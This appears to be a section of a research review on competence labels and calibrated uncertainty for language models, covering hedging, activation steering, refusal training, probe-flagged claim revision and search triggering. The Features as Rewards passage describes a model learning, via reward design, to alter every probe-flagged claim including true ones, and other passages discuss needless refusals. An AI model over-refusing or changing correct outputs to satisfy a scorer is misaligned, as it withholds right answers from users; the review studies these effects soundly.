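The closest successor to the BlenderBot system leaves the answering model untrained. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample 20 answers to a question and group them by meaning. The best-performing version uses the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence estimate. They adjust this estimate using graded examples, find the five hedging phrases whose usual interpretation is closest to it, and have a separate model rewrite the answer with those phrases as a guide. On three question sets, this cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%. A language model can evidently express a numerical estimate in words, but the wording followed the estimate less closely when the researchers gave the rewriting model the number and let it choose its own phrases. The evidence is weaker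 because three language models, rather than human readers, judged how confident the answers sounded.

Ji and colleagues adjust the model's tone by editing its hidden states. They compute a direction, r, by taking the average hidden state over questions the model answers with doubt and subtracting the average over questions it answers plainly. While the model writes, they add αr to each hidden state. The strength α is the gap between how uncertain the model is and how much doubt it would normally express, and it is zero if the model already expresses enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average across three question sets. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

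Those results depend on measuring uncertainty by sampling several answers. Ji and colleagues also tried using probes to predict it from the question, which takes less compute but is less accurate. Confident errors then fell only to about 26.8%, a little over half the improvement from sampling. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the probes also made the model express about twice as much doubt about its correct answers.

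Mielke and colleagues suggested "baking in" the right tone, so that the chatbot would no longer need a predictor when in use. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did this with Gemini 1.0. They got probabilities by asking the model whether each of its answers was true, corrected them using graded examples, and converted them to phrases such as "highly unlikely". They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with these phrases added. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measured confidence by how much ten sampled answers agreed. OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on a score similar to the one Liu and colleagues used, where 0.5 means that wording and consistency are unrelated. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the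 question set.

Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by putting the hedge after the answer, while Eikema and colleagues got better scores by working it into the sentence. However, the first study compared the wording with accuracy, and the second compared it with consistency. In both cases, the trained model receives no label, so developers cannot correct a bad estimate without retraining the model.

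Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. A second model then turns the scores into hedges, so developers can adapt the style of the hedges to different readers without repeating the expensive training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B reached 0.82 and 0.83 on the paper's metric, well above GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the confidence scores come from the answering model, not from an outside predictor.

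In all of these systems a person reads the hedge, but *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) adds hedges for a language model to read, which is closer to giving the model a competence label. The model first writes short notes of what it knows, and a small predictor estimates whether each note is true. The same model, with no further training, then answers the question using the notes and reference material that may be wrong. Each note comes with "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly", depending mainly on the predictor's estimate, though notes that seem useful for the question get a more confident phrase. When every note came with "I am confident", the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell by 7.1 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that models can make some use of graded claims about what they know even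 without being trained to do so.

Pham and Tran's predictor also worked about as well without the model's hidden states, which changed its AUROC by at most 0.007 on any of three test sets when included. But it did worse when trained on another model's records. Its AUROC on Llama's notes was 0.82 to 0.83 after training on Llama's notes and 0.66 to 0.69 after training on Qwen's.

### How people read the hedges

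Well-placed hedges change what people believe. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged exactly the statements that were wrong. People's acceptance of these statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed (79% to 74%). No real predictor is that accurate, and when a second version of the experiment also hedged some correct statements, people's ratings of how likely those were to be correct fell from about 82 to 59 out of 100.

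Words also convey probabilities imprecisely. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence or 70%. Yeh and colleagues allow for this by storing a range of interpretations for each phrase, but a reader still sees only the phrase. Under BlenderBot's threshold of 0.375, the 30% reading would count as doubt and the 70% reading as confidence.

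## Can the prediction decide whether the model answers, refuses or corrects itself?

If the model is predicted to be wrong, the system can go beyond changing the tone of the reply and make the model refuse, take back something it has written or look the answer up. The predictor's mistakes then do more harm. For example, a needless refusal hides a right answer that the user could still have read if the model had only hedged.

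### How *UALIGN* turns estimates into behaviour

*UALIGN*, which Xue and colleagues first posted in December 2024, trains a model to answer or refuse with two estimates in its prompt. To measure them, the researchers ask each training question ten times at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the model close to its likeliest answers. Each attempt has a different sample question and answer in front of it. The two estimates are

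c = (number of correct answers) / 10

e = −Σ p(s) log p(s), summed over the distinct meanings s

Here p(s) is the share of the ten answers that have meaning s, so "Kuhn" and "Richard Kuhn" count together. The first estimate, c, is the confidence score. The second, e, is the *semantic entropy*, which is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they scatter. For the question about the 1938 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, four possible sets of answers give these values (with natural logarithms):

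| Ten answers | c | e |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Kuhn 4, Butenandt 3, Hahn 2, Haworth 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Kuhn 4, Butenandt 6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Butenandt 10 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same confidence, but "Kuhn" is the most common answer only in the row with the higher entropy. Xue and colleagues add entropy for such cases. A rule based on confidence alone might refuse at 40% confidence even when the right answer is the most common one. Entropy is much less useful without confidence, because it is zero both when the model is always right and when it always gives the same wrong answer.

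Measuring c requires an answer key, which isn't available when the model is in use, so the two question-only predictors supply both estimates. Each predictor is the original model with a small set of extra trained weights. On TriviaQA, the confidence predictor had an AUROC of about 0.80 for Llama-3-8B and 0.82 for Mistral-7B. The predictors add little delay. Llama-3 took 66 minutes to get through the TriviaQA test questions with them and 58 minutes without.

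The answering model then trains by reinforcement learning, with the question and the two predicted estimates in its prompt, to maximise the average of

θ(x, y, c, e) − β · KL[π(x, c, e) ‖ π₀(x)]

where θ is the score that the reward model, the separate model that judges correctness, gives to answer y to question x. In the penalty term, KL measures how far the new model's distribution over answers, π, has moved from the original's, π₀, and β sets how much that counts.

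The formula gives no separate score for a refusal. The reference answers to unknown questions are refusals, but Xue and colleagues' training formula for the reward model uses the sampled answers. The reward for refusing therefore depends on how the reward model scores a kind of reply that may be rare in its training data.

The same formula uses the measured values of c and e. If the reward model was trained on measured values, a confidence of zero always came with a wrong answer in its training data. During reinforcement learning, the estimates come from predictors that make mistakes, so the reward model may give those estimates too much weight.

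### What the estimates add

Xue and colleagues report two scores. They define *precision* as the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, counting a question as known if at least one in ten of the model's answers to it is right. *Truthfulness* is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or does not know and refuses, so a lucky answer to an unknown question does not count. The table gives averages, in percent, over three test sets that resemble the training data: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and NQ-Open (real Google searches).

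| Method | Llama-3-8B precision | Llama-3-8B truthfulness | Mistral-7B precision | Mistral-7B truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with two examples | 65.62 | 40.32 | 66.21 | 38.43 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.46 | 38.18 | 63.74 | 37.08 |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning to refuse unknown questions) | 64.04 | 39.48 | 59.49 | 36.29 |
| Reinforcement learning without the estimates | 68.03 | 41.72 | 68.11 | 39.45 |
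| *UALIGN* | 70.72 | 43.71 | 70.82 | 41.79 |
| *UALIGN* without confidence | 67.45 | 41.01 | 65.52 | 38.83 |
| *UALIGN* without entropy | 70.16 | 44.25 | 68.43 | 40.56 |

The fairest comparison is with reinforcement learning without the estimates, which is otherwise the same method. Adding the estimates raised precision by 2.7 points for both models and truthfulness by 2.0 to 2.3 points. That is a modest but consistent gain. (The models also did better than this baseline on an unfamiliar dataset.)

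Nearly all of the benefit comes from the confidence score. With entropy alone, both models did slightly worse than with no estimates at all. Dropping entropy and keeping confidence raised Llama's average truthfulness from 43.71 to 44.25 but lowered Mistral's by 1.2 points. Llama's rise could easily be chance, since a third of the average comes from SciQ, which has only 1,000 questions. The reward model also benefited mainly from confidence. For Llama, its average accuracy on the three test sets was 76% with neither estimate or with entropy alone, 80% with confidence alone and 82% with both.

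The published scores do not show how often the models refused, but a rough calculation suggests that they rarely did. If a model never refuses, its truthfulness equals its precision times the share of questions it knows. With plain prompting, Llama scored 50.28% for precision and 20.11% for truthfulness on NQ-Open, so it knew about 40% of the questions. After *UALIGN* training, it correctly answered 56.60% of the known questions, or 22.6% of all questions. Its truthfulness was 26.09%, which leaves justified refusals on about 3.5% of all questions. Since about 60% of the questions were unknown, the model refused only about one in seventeen of those. The same calculation leaves almost no refusals on SciQ. On TriviaQA it gives a slightly negative number, so the published figures are not fully consistent and the estimate is rough. Even so, *UALIGN* seems to have helped mainly by getting the model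 to answer more questions correctly, and it is weak evidence that a label can teach a model when to refuse.

It is also unclear whether the answering model uses the estimates in its prompt. The baseline without estimates removes them from both the answering model and the reward model, so the whole gain could come from better grading during training. Xue and colleagues say that the estimates help by making the reward scores more precise. Giving the estimates only to the reward model would show whether better grading alone explains the gain, but they do not report this test.

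Another way to check whether the trained model uses the estimates would be to give it wrong ones. If it answers in the same way when the confidence score belongs to a different question, it is ignoring the score. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test with shuffled or deliberately false estimates. The test in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* would work on a model trained on competence labels, because the test sets the stated probability that an answer is correct to seven values between 20% and 95%, regardless of the true probability.

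Xue and colleagues checked whether training made the predictors out of date by measuring confidence on the 9,960 TriviaQA test questions before and after training. The number of questions with a confidence below 0.25 fell from 2,404 to 2,116, and the number at 0.75 or above rose from 4,261 to 4,469. They concluded that the shift was small enough to leave the predictors unchanged. These counts show only net changes, not how many individual questions moved up or down.

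### Correcting claims that a probe has flagged

A model can revise one doubtful claim in a long answer instead of refusing the whole question. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to revise individual claims that a predictor flags. They call their method RLFR, for "reinforcement learning from feature rewards".

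The predictor consists of two probes that read Gemma's hidden states as it writes. One marks where each factual claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false. The training data came from Gemma's long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost five million claims from these answers and checked each with a web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.

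When the estimated chance that a claim is false reaches 0.7, the system gives Gemma a separate prompt. In this prompt, the text is presented as a student's work, with a note that a grader has flagged the claim as possibly false. Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation that carries out its choice. The system inserts any correction or retraction into the original answer, and Gemma continues writing from there. In an answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for instance, Gemma referred to a raid on a logging operation, then added "actually, let me check that" and explained that the government had seized company records. The competence label here is a sentence about a particular claim, and it appears only when the predictor expects an error.

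Gemma was poor at this task before training. Given 1.14 million false claims, it maintained 39.5% of them, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, mostly because Gemma changed the wrong thing. Of the retractions, 69% withdrew the right part of the claim. Retracting is easier because a correction also requires the right fact.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded better revisions. Two further probes scored them, one for corrections and one for retractions. These probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could not raise its score by changing its own hidden states. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. In the best-performing version, Gemma writes 32 revisions of each flagged claim. The system takes the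 most common action among them, then picks the highest-scoring revision of that type.

Probes are better than Gemma at choosing among Gemma's revisions. The researchers drew 256 revisions per claim from the untrained model. The revisions the probes picked dealt properly with about 34% of the errors caught, compared with about 22% for those Gemma rated highest.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

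Prasad and colleagues report that their system cut false claims by 58%. The figure counts a retracted claim as removed, and it applies to the trained model and the probes working together, a condition that Goodfire repeats in its own announcement. It has three parts, which are easiest to follow as false claims per answer:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
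| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| After training, with no revisions inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With revisions inserted as Gemma writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the revisions themselves fix or spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

(The counts are averages calculated from the paper's results for three training runs.)

Once an answer contains a few revisions, Gemma makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. This accounts for the largest part of the reduction in false claims, more than repairing the flagged claims does. The researchers suggest that Gemma learns from the revisions to be more cautious. It also makes somewhat fewer claims overall, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but that drop is too small to explain most of the effect.

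Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own revisions inserted, made about 31% fewer false claims. Fine-tuning on graded revisions raised the reduction to 39% in a single run. Reinforcement learning accounted for the remaining 19 points or so and made the greatest difference to the quality of the revisions. Gemini graded both the data used to train the probes and the final results, so any consistent errors in its grading would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

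### What happens to 1,000 claims

The monitor flags 56% of the false claims (its recall), and 85% of the claims it flags are false (its precision). The trained model fixes 22% of the false claims that the monitor flags, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| False, and the monitor misses it | 88 |
| False, flagged and fixed | 25 |
| False, flagged and retracted | 40 |
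| False, flagged and mishandled | 47 |
| True, but flagged by mistake | 20 |
| True and left alone | 780 |

The monitor raises 132 flags, 112 of them justified. After Gemma responds to the flags, 135 false claims remain, of which 88 were never flagged and 47 were flagged but not fixed. If Gemma also changes all 20 true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, the number of bad claims falls from 200 to 155, a little over a fifth. Gemma replaces only 25 of the 200 errors with the right fact. A better monitor would help most with the 88 missed errors, but fixing the other 47 would take a model that has learned more facts or retracts more often. Lowering the threshold of 0.7 would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

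Gemma could in principle protect the 20 true claims by choosing to maintain them. Before training, it maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, depending on the run. After training, it maintained 0.1% or less, and none with the best of 32 revisions. In a version of the test that did not insert revisions, the figure had already fallen to between 3% and 9% after 60 of the 360 training steps.

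Gemma learned to treat every flag as correct because changing a flagged claim always earned a higher reward than keeping it. Maintaining a claim earned zero, even when the claim was true, while any legible and specific correction earned at least 0.1 and a retraction earned at least 0.065. The probes that scored revisions had also been trained only on revisions of false claims, so they had no examples of a revision making a true claim false.

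The model lost little from the training in this case, because whether it maintained a claim had almost no relation to whether the claim was true. Before training, it maintained about 38% of the true claims flagged by mistake and 39.5% of the false claims in the training data. A stronger model, better able to recognise mistaken flags, would lose more from the same training. The obvious remedy would be to reward the model for maintaining true claims, but the training data would then have to include true claims flagged by mistake.

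A wrong revision can also derail the rest of an answer, so counting wrong revisions can understate the damage. Later in the *Silverthorne* answer, Gemma wrote a retraction saying it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues saw answers derail like this about 3% of the time. They expect that a more capable model and training with the revisions in place would prevent it.

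### Looking the answer up

If a model can search for facts it lacks, a false "unknown" label does much less harm. The system runs an unnecessary search, and the user waits a little longer but still gets an answer. A separate program can also read the label and either pass on the question alone or add search results to it, so the answering model doesn't need training to interpret the label.

In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a predictor of this sort, the Knowledge Boundary Model. They sampled 30 answers to each training question from Qwen2-7B and labelled the question "known" if a score passed 0.9. The score is the share of right answers in one version and *certainty* in the other, which measures how closely the answers agree and can be computed without an answer key. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2-7B to predict the label from the question. A prediction of "unknown" triggers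 a Google search. The averages below cover 11 English and Chinese test sets.

| When the system searches | Average score | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.41 | 0% |
| Always | 79.16 | 100% |
| When the accuracy-based label is "unknown" | 78.77 | 67.5% |
| At random, equally often | 74.65 | 67.5% |
| When the certainty-based label is "unknown" | 79.22 | 86.5% |
| At random, equally often | 77.72 | 86.5% |

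The accuracy-based predictor avoided about a third of the searches and lost 0.39 points. Skipping the same share of searches at random lost 4.5 points, so the predictor did identify questions that Qwen could answer alone. The certainty-based version lost nothing but avoided only 13.5% of the searches. With the accuracy-based predictor, the total time per question fell only from 2.5 seconds to 2.2, so most of the saving is in search fees and in the amount of text the model has to read.

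Searching can also make answers worse. On a Chinese medical exam, Qwen scored 74.25% from memory and 68.40% with search results. When it searched only for the 30% of questions that the accuracy-based predictor selected, it scored 73.28%. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the harm falls on questions the model already gets right at least 80% of the time, where irrelevant or misleading results can lead it away from the right answer. Wrongly labeling a question "unknown" therefore usually does little harm, but the unneeded search can sometimes make the answer worse.

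Labels made for one model can fail badly with another. The researchers used the same predictor, trained on Qwen2-7B's record, to decide when three other models should search. On WebQA, a Chinese-language question set, the accuracy-based labels left Qwen2-72B only half a point below its score when it always searched (91.4% against 91.9%), but Llama3-70B fell 13 points short (77.9% against 90.9%). Llama3-70B is much larger than Qwen2-7B, but it could answer only 48.7% of these questions from memory, compared with 70.1% for Qwen2-7B. Many of the "known" labels that were correct for Qwen2-7B were therefore wrong for Llama3-70B. Although models can often predict one another's success, a predictor trained on one model's record cannot show where a different model has gaps.

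Later systems make finer decisions. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Adaptive-RAG, which uses a classifier to choose between answering a question directly, searching once and searching several times. It also describes RAGRouter, which selects one of several models to answer. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) uses an uncertainty score to determine whether to search before the next reasoning step.

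*Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) predicts whether a search would help, not just whether the model knows the answer. Its classifier uses the hidden states of a model that answers questions about images to predict whether the model would be right with a search and whether it would be right without one. Under a cautious rule, the system searches only when the classifier predicts that a search would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Under a liberal rule, it searches unless the classifier predicts that a search would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The rules differ only when the classifier predicts that a search would make no difference, so the choice between them depends on the resources a search uses and how far the designers trust the classifier. A single "unknown" label would not separate the questions that a search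 would solve from those that the model would get wrong even with one.

A predictor can also interrupt a model's reasoning without calling for outside documents. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer while the model is still working on a problem, and the system uses this estimate to decide when to insert a step of asking and answering a question. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but without a separate predictor. The agent states its own confidence at each step and reconsiders when that confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher. This is simpler to build and needs no training, but it doesn't trigger a check when the agent is confidently wrong.

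## How much should a model trust a label it cannot check?

A competence label is evidence, and its weight should depend on how often the predictor is wrong. After training, Prasad and colleagues' Gemma model changed almost every claim the probes flagged, whether true or false. That would be the right policy only if the probes never made mistakes. Real predictors do make mistakes, so a model should sometimes overrule the label, and Bayes' rule gives the conditions for doing so.

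### The ideal weight

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a model's own evidence gives it a 90% chance of being right, its odds are 9. Once it receives a label,

odds after = odds before × P(label | right) / P(label | wrong)

The fraction is the label's *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the label appears on questions the model gets right divided by how often it appears on questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a predictor labels 95% of each kind correctly. It gives "unknown" to 5% of the questions the model gets right and 95% of those it gets wrong, so the likelihood ratio of "unknown" is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The model's odds of being right fall from 9 to 0.47, which is a 32% chance. If the predictor labels only 75% of each kind correctly, the ratio is 1/3 and the odds fall to 3, which is still a 75% chance.

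Whether the model should answer also depends on the cost of a mistake. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model should abstain when the label "unknown" comes from the 95% predictor and answer when it comes from the 75% predictor. The 85% threshold in Terven and colleagues' scoring rule corresponds to a λ of about 5.7, and at that value the model should abstain in both cases.

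A model that learned from the 95% labels would keep abstaining if developers switched to the 75% labels. The table shows what happens on 1,000 questions when λ = 1 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each.

| Accuracy of labels in use | Abstentions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score if the model obeys "unknown" | Score if it ignores the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
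| 95% | 140 | 855 | 5 | 850 | 800 |
| 75% | 300 | 675 | 25 | 650 | 800 |

Following the labels gains 50 points in the first case and loses 150 in the second. Following a "known" label can also help or hurt, depending on the predictor's accuracy. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a "known" label from a 95% accurate predictor raises that chance to 83%, so the model should answer. The same label from a 75% accurate predictor raises it only to 43%, so the model should abstain.

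When λ = 1, a label should change the model's decision only if the predictor's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. If the model is 90% confident in an answer, the predictor must be right more than 90% of the time, both on questions the model knows and on questions it doesn't. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for predictors' scores, that requires an AUROC of about 0.965. An "unknown" label should lower a 90% chance of being right only to about 81% if the predictor has an AUROC of 0.75, and to about 68% if it has an AUROC of 0.89. Typical yes-or-no labels should rarely stop a confident model from answering, unless mistakes are heavily penalized. At the 85% threshold, a predictor that is right 62% of the time is enough to stop a model that is 90% confident.

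It follows that no fixed rule such as "always follow this predictor" suits every model. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) prove a version of this for sources that suggest answers. Consulting a source helps only if its reliability exceeds

(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

where G is the model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. Suppose a weak model has accuracies of 60%, 95% and 20%. It gains from any source that is right more than 53% of the time. A stronger model with accuracies of 90%, 98% and 50% needs a source that is right more than 83% of the time. A source that is right 70% of the time would help the first model and harm the second.

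### The weights models use by default

Models do not seem to do this arithmetic without training. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with an answer suggested by a predictor, and told them how accurate the predictor was. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds a model gives the suggested answer by 361. It typically multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. The study used suggested answers rather than competence labels, but the ideal increase would be the same for a "known" label whose accuracy rose from 5% to 95%.

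Models can also give their own evidence too little weight. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial preference among answers survives after it sees an outside answer. The ideal weight is 1, but nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose a model is 90% confident, which is odds of 9. A weight of 0.4 would reduce those odds to 9^0.4, or about 2.4, which is 71% confidence. The model would then wrongly abstain after the 75% predictor's "unknown", even if it judged the predictor's accuracy perfectly.

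Deciding when to abstain is a separate difficulty. Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and found that the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. The researchers then had a program abstain for each model whenever its stated confidence fell below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Newer models may respond better to penalties, but a developer can avoid the problem by having the model combine the evidence and a program apply the threshold.

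### Why labels are less accurate in use

Training can teach a model how far to trust a label, but the model will learn to trust labels too much if the ones in training are more accurate than the ones it gets in use. Developers can base each training label on graded answers, so it is nearly always right. Once the model is in use, its labels have to come from a predictor, which may be wrong more often.

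A model trained on near-perfect labels learns that "unknown" almost always means it would be wrong. The training also does little to teach it to use its own evidence, because that evidence almost never changes which reply is correct. Both effects cause problems when real predictions replace the graded labels.

Training on predicted labels narrows the gap but may not close it. A predictor usually does better on the questions it learned from than on new ones, because it has partly memorised them. It might be right 95% of the time on its training questions and 75% of the time elsewhere, which would reproduce the worked example. Both problems could affect Xue and colleagues' work, since their reward model learned from measured scores and their predictors learned from the same questions as their answering model.

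Researchers have dealt with this mismatch for longer in image classifiers. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first predicts features that people can name, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and the second uses those features to reach a conclusion, such as how severe the arthritis is. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared training the second part on the true features with training it on the first part's predictions. Training on predictions reduced the typical error in grading x-rays from 0.435 to 0.418, a difference within the variation between training runs. It made no real difference in identifying birds (24.3% errors with predictions, 24.0% with true features).

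The mismatch may still be harmful. The first part got about 97% of the bird features right, so the second part had few errors to adapt to. The second part also could not see the image, so it had no other evidence to use when a feature looked wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes training on predicted features as free of the mismatch. That is true only if the first part is as accurate on new images as on its training images, because Koh and colleagues trained the second part on predictions for the same images the first part had learned from.

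### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by a label's likelihood ratio is correct only if the label adds information the model doesn't already have. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer, and a probe reads that confidence from its hidden states and issues the label "known". If such labels are right 75% of the time and the model treats this one as independent evidence, it will raise its confidence from 70% to 87.5%. Its real chance of being right is still 70%, so at the 85% threshold it would answer when it should abstain.

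In Kawada and Kellis's theory, if two sources are perfectly correlated, the second deserves no weight. In their tests, models largely discounted a message that repeated the previous one word for word, but not a second message that was different. A label from a probe would not look like a repetition, because the model never wrote down the confidence that the probe reads, so it may not easily recognise the overlap.

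A label can overlap heavily with the model's own judgement. Kumaran and colleagues compared their probe's score with several other measures over 7,223 trials. The score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma went on to endorse or reject its own answer, 0.60 with Gemma's stated confidence and 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A label based on that score would mostly repeat the conclusion Gemma was about to reach anyway. They had trained this probe to predict Gemma's verdict, so one trained on correctness might overlap less, but Lu found that such probes also tend to follow the model's judgement.

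A label from a model's hidden states can still be useful when the model's output doesn't reflect the information in those states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probabilities distorted. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that hidden states clearly showed when a model was working from corrupted input, but the model made little use of this information in its final answer.

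A probe may help less as models improve. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times when asked whether a statement followed from given premises. It was right half the time, while a probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time. Much of the probe's signal was also present in how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the preference in the smallest model, but only 0.010 and 0.008 higher in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the larger models, correcting the output's bias towards "yes" would probably have helped about as much as a probe.

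Predictors that never see the hidden states also share some of the model's evidence, since both can use a subject's obscurity as a sign that a question is hard. The amount of overlap is difficult to calculate, but the answering model can learn to allow for it by training on the labels it will later receive. It can then learn how often its answers are right when its own confidence is 70% and the label is "known". What it learns applies only to that predictor, because a replacement with the same accuracy but less overlap should be given more weight.

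### Teaching a model to expect mistakes

This works only if training rewards correct replies rather than replies that match the label. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 800 artificial questions with hints from two sources, one of which carried no information. In one version of the experiment, the model at first gave that source no weight. They then rewarded the model for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source the hint came from. The uninformative source began to influence the model's answers, though less than the informative one did. In theory, this reward multiplies the odds of a suggested answer by a fixed amount, about 5.3 with their settings, however reliable the source is.

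Fine-tuning teaches a model to obey the label in the same way if every "unknown" label is paired with a refusal. Developers could instead show a refusal only when the model would have answered wrongly. With the 75% predictor and a model that is 90% sure, three in four of the "unknown" examples would then show an answer, so the model would learn to answer. Choosing the more likely reply is equivalent to setting a penalty of λ = 1. For other penalties, developers could use reinforcement learning and include the penalty in the reward.

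Asaria and colleagues compare two ways to choose which questions a model learns to refuse in abstention training. One selects the questions the model originally got wrong. The other uses the model's own token probabilities, so it needs no answer key, but the model would also learn the mistakes in that signal.

**Held-out labels.** The most direct remedy for the gap between training and use is to label each training question with a predictor that was not trained on it. Developers can divide the questions into five parts, train a predictor on four of them and use it to label the fifth, then repeat this until every part has labels. The labels should then be about as accurate as those for new questions of the same kind. Training five predictors instead of one adds little compute if they are probes. This method does not help with unfamiliar subjects, where the predictor may do worse than on any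 of the five parts.

**Predicted labels for some examples.** *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) tests a related remedy on a system that predicts what a person will do next. The system receives sensor data and a list of the person's actions so far. The researchers trained it with the true list, then replaced the list with the output of a recognition model that was right 82% of the time. They also trained a second version in which each action on the list had a 50% chance of being a prediction. In the table, "next action" is how often the true next action was among the system's five best guesses, and "goal" is how often the system identified the person's overall aim.

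| Labels in training | Labels in use | Next action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| True | True, with 20% changed at random | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| True | Predicted | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Half predicted | Predicted | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Half predicted | True | 81.1% | 76.1% |

Training on predicted labels regained 3.8 of the 10.1 points lost on the next action and 1.6 of the 10.2 lost on the goal. Most of the gap remains, although the paper concludes that this "essentially closes the deployment gap". Probably no training could close all of it, because training can correct a model's trust in a label but can't make the label more informative. The true labels were new information, but the predicted labels came from the same recognition model that processed the sensor data, so they added little to what the system already had. The recognition model had probably also learned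 from the same training episodes, so training on held-out labels might have regained somewhat more.

If developers have only graded labels, they can make some of them wrong on purpose. Reducing the share of correct labels from *a* to *b* requires flipping a fraction (a − b)/(2a − 1) of them, so going from 95% to 75% means flipping 22%. The results for human activity suggest that random flips don't imitate real mistakes well. In Soleimani and colleagues' experiments, random errors in 20% of the labels lowered performance on the goal by 4.0 points, while the recognition model's own errors, at a slightly lower rate, lowered it by 10.2. Real errors tend to involve actions that look alike, and several can fall in the same episode. A competence predictor's errors would probably cluster too, for instance on questions that look easy but that the model gets wrong. Copying the predictor's actual mistakes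 on held-out questions would therefore be better than flipping labels at random.

Image generation offers the clearest evidence that damaging the input in training can help. In *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*, Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021) used one model to produce a small image and a second to enlarge it. The second model learned from shrunken real photographs, but in use it received generated images, which contain flaws. The researchers scored the results by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. A single model that directly produced the large image scored 2.35. The two-model system scored 6.02, so the mismatch more than cancelled the advantage of splitting the work. Adding a little noise to the small images improved the score to 3.41, and adding much more noise improved it to 2.13.

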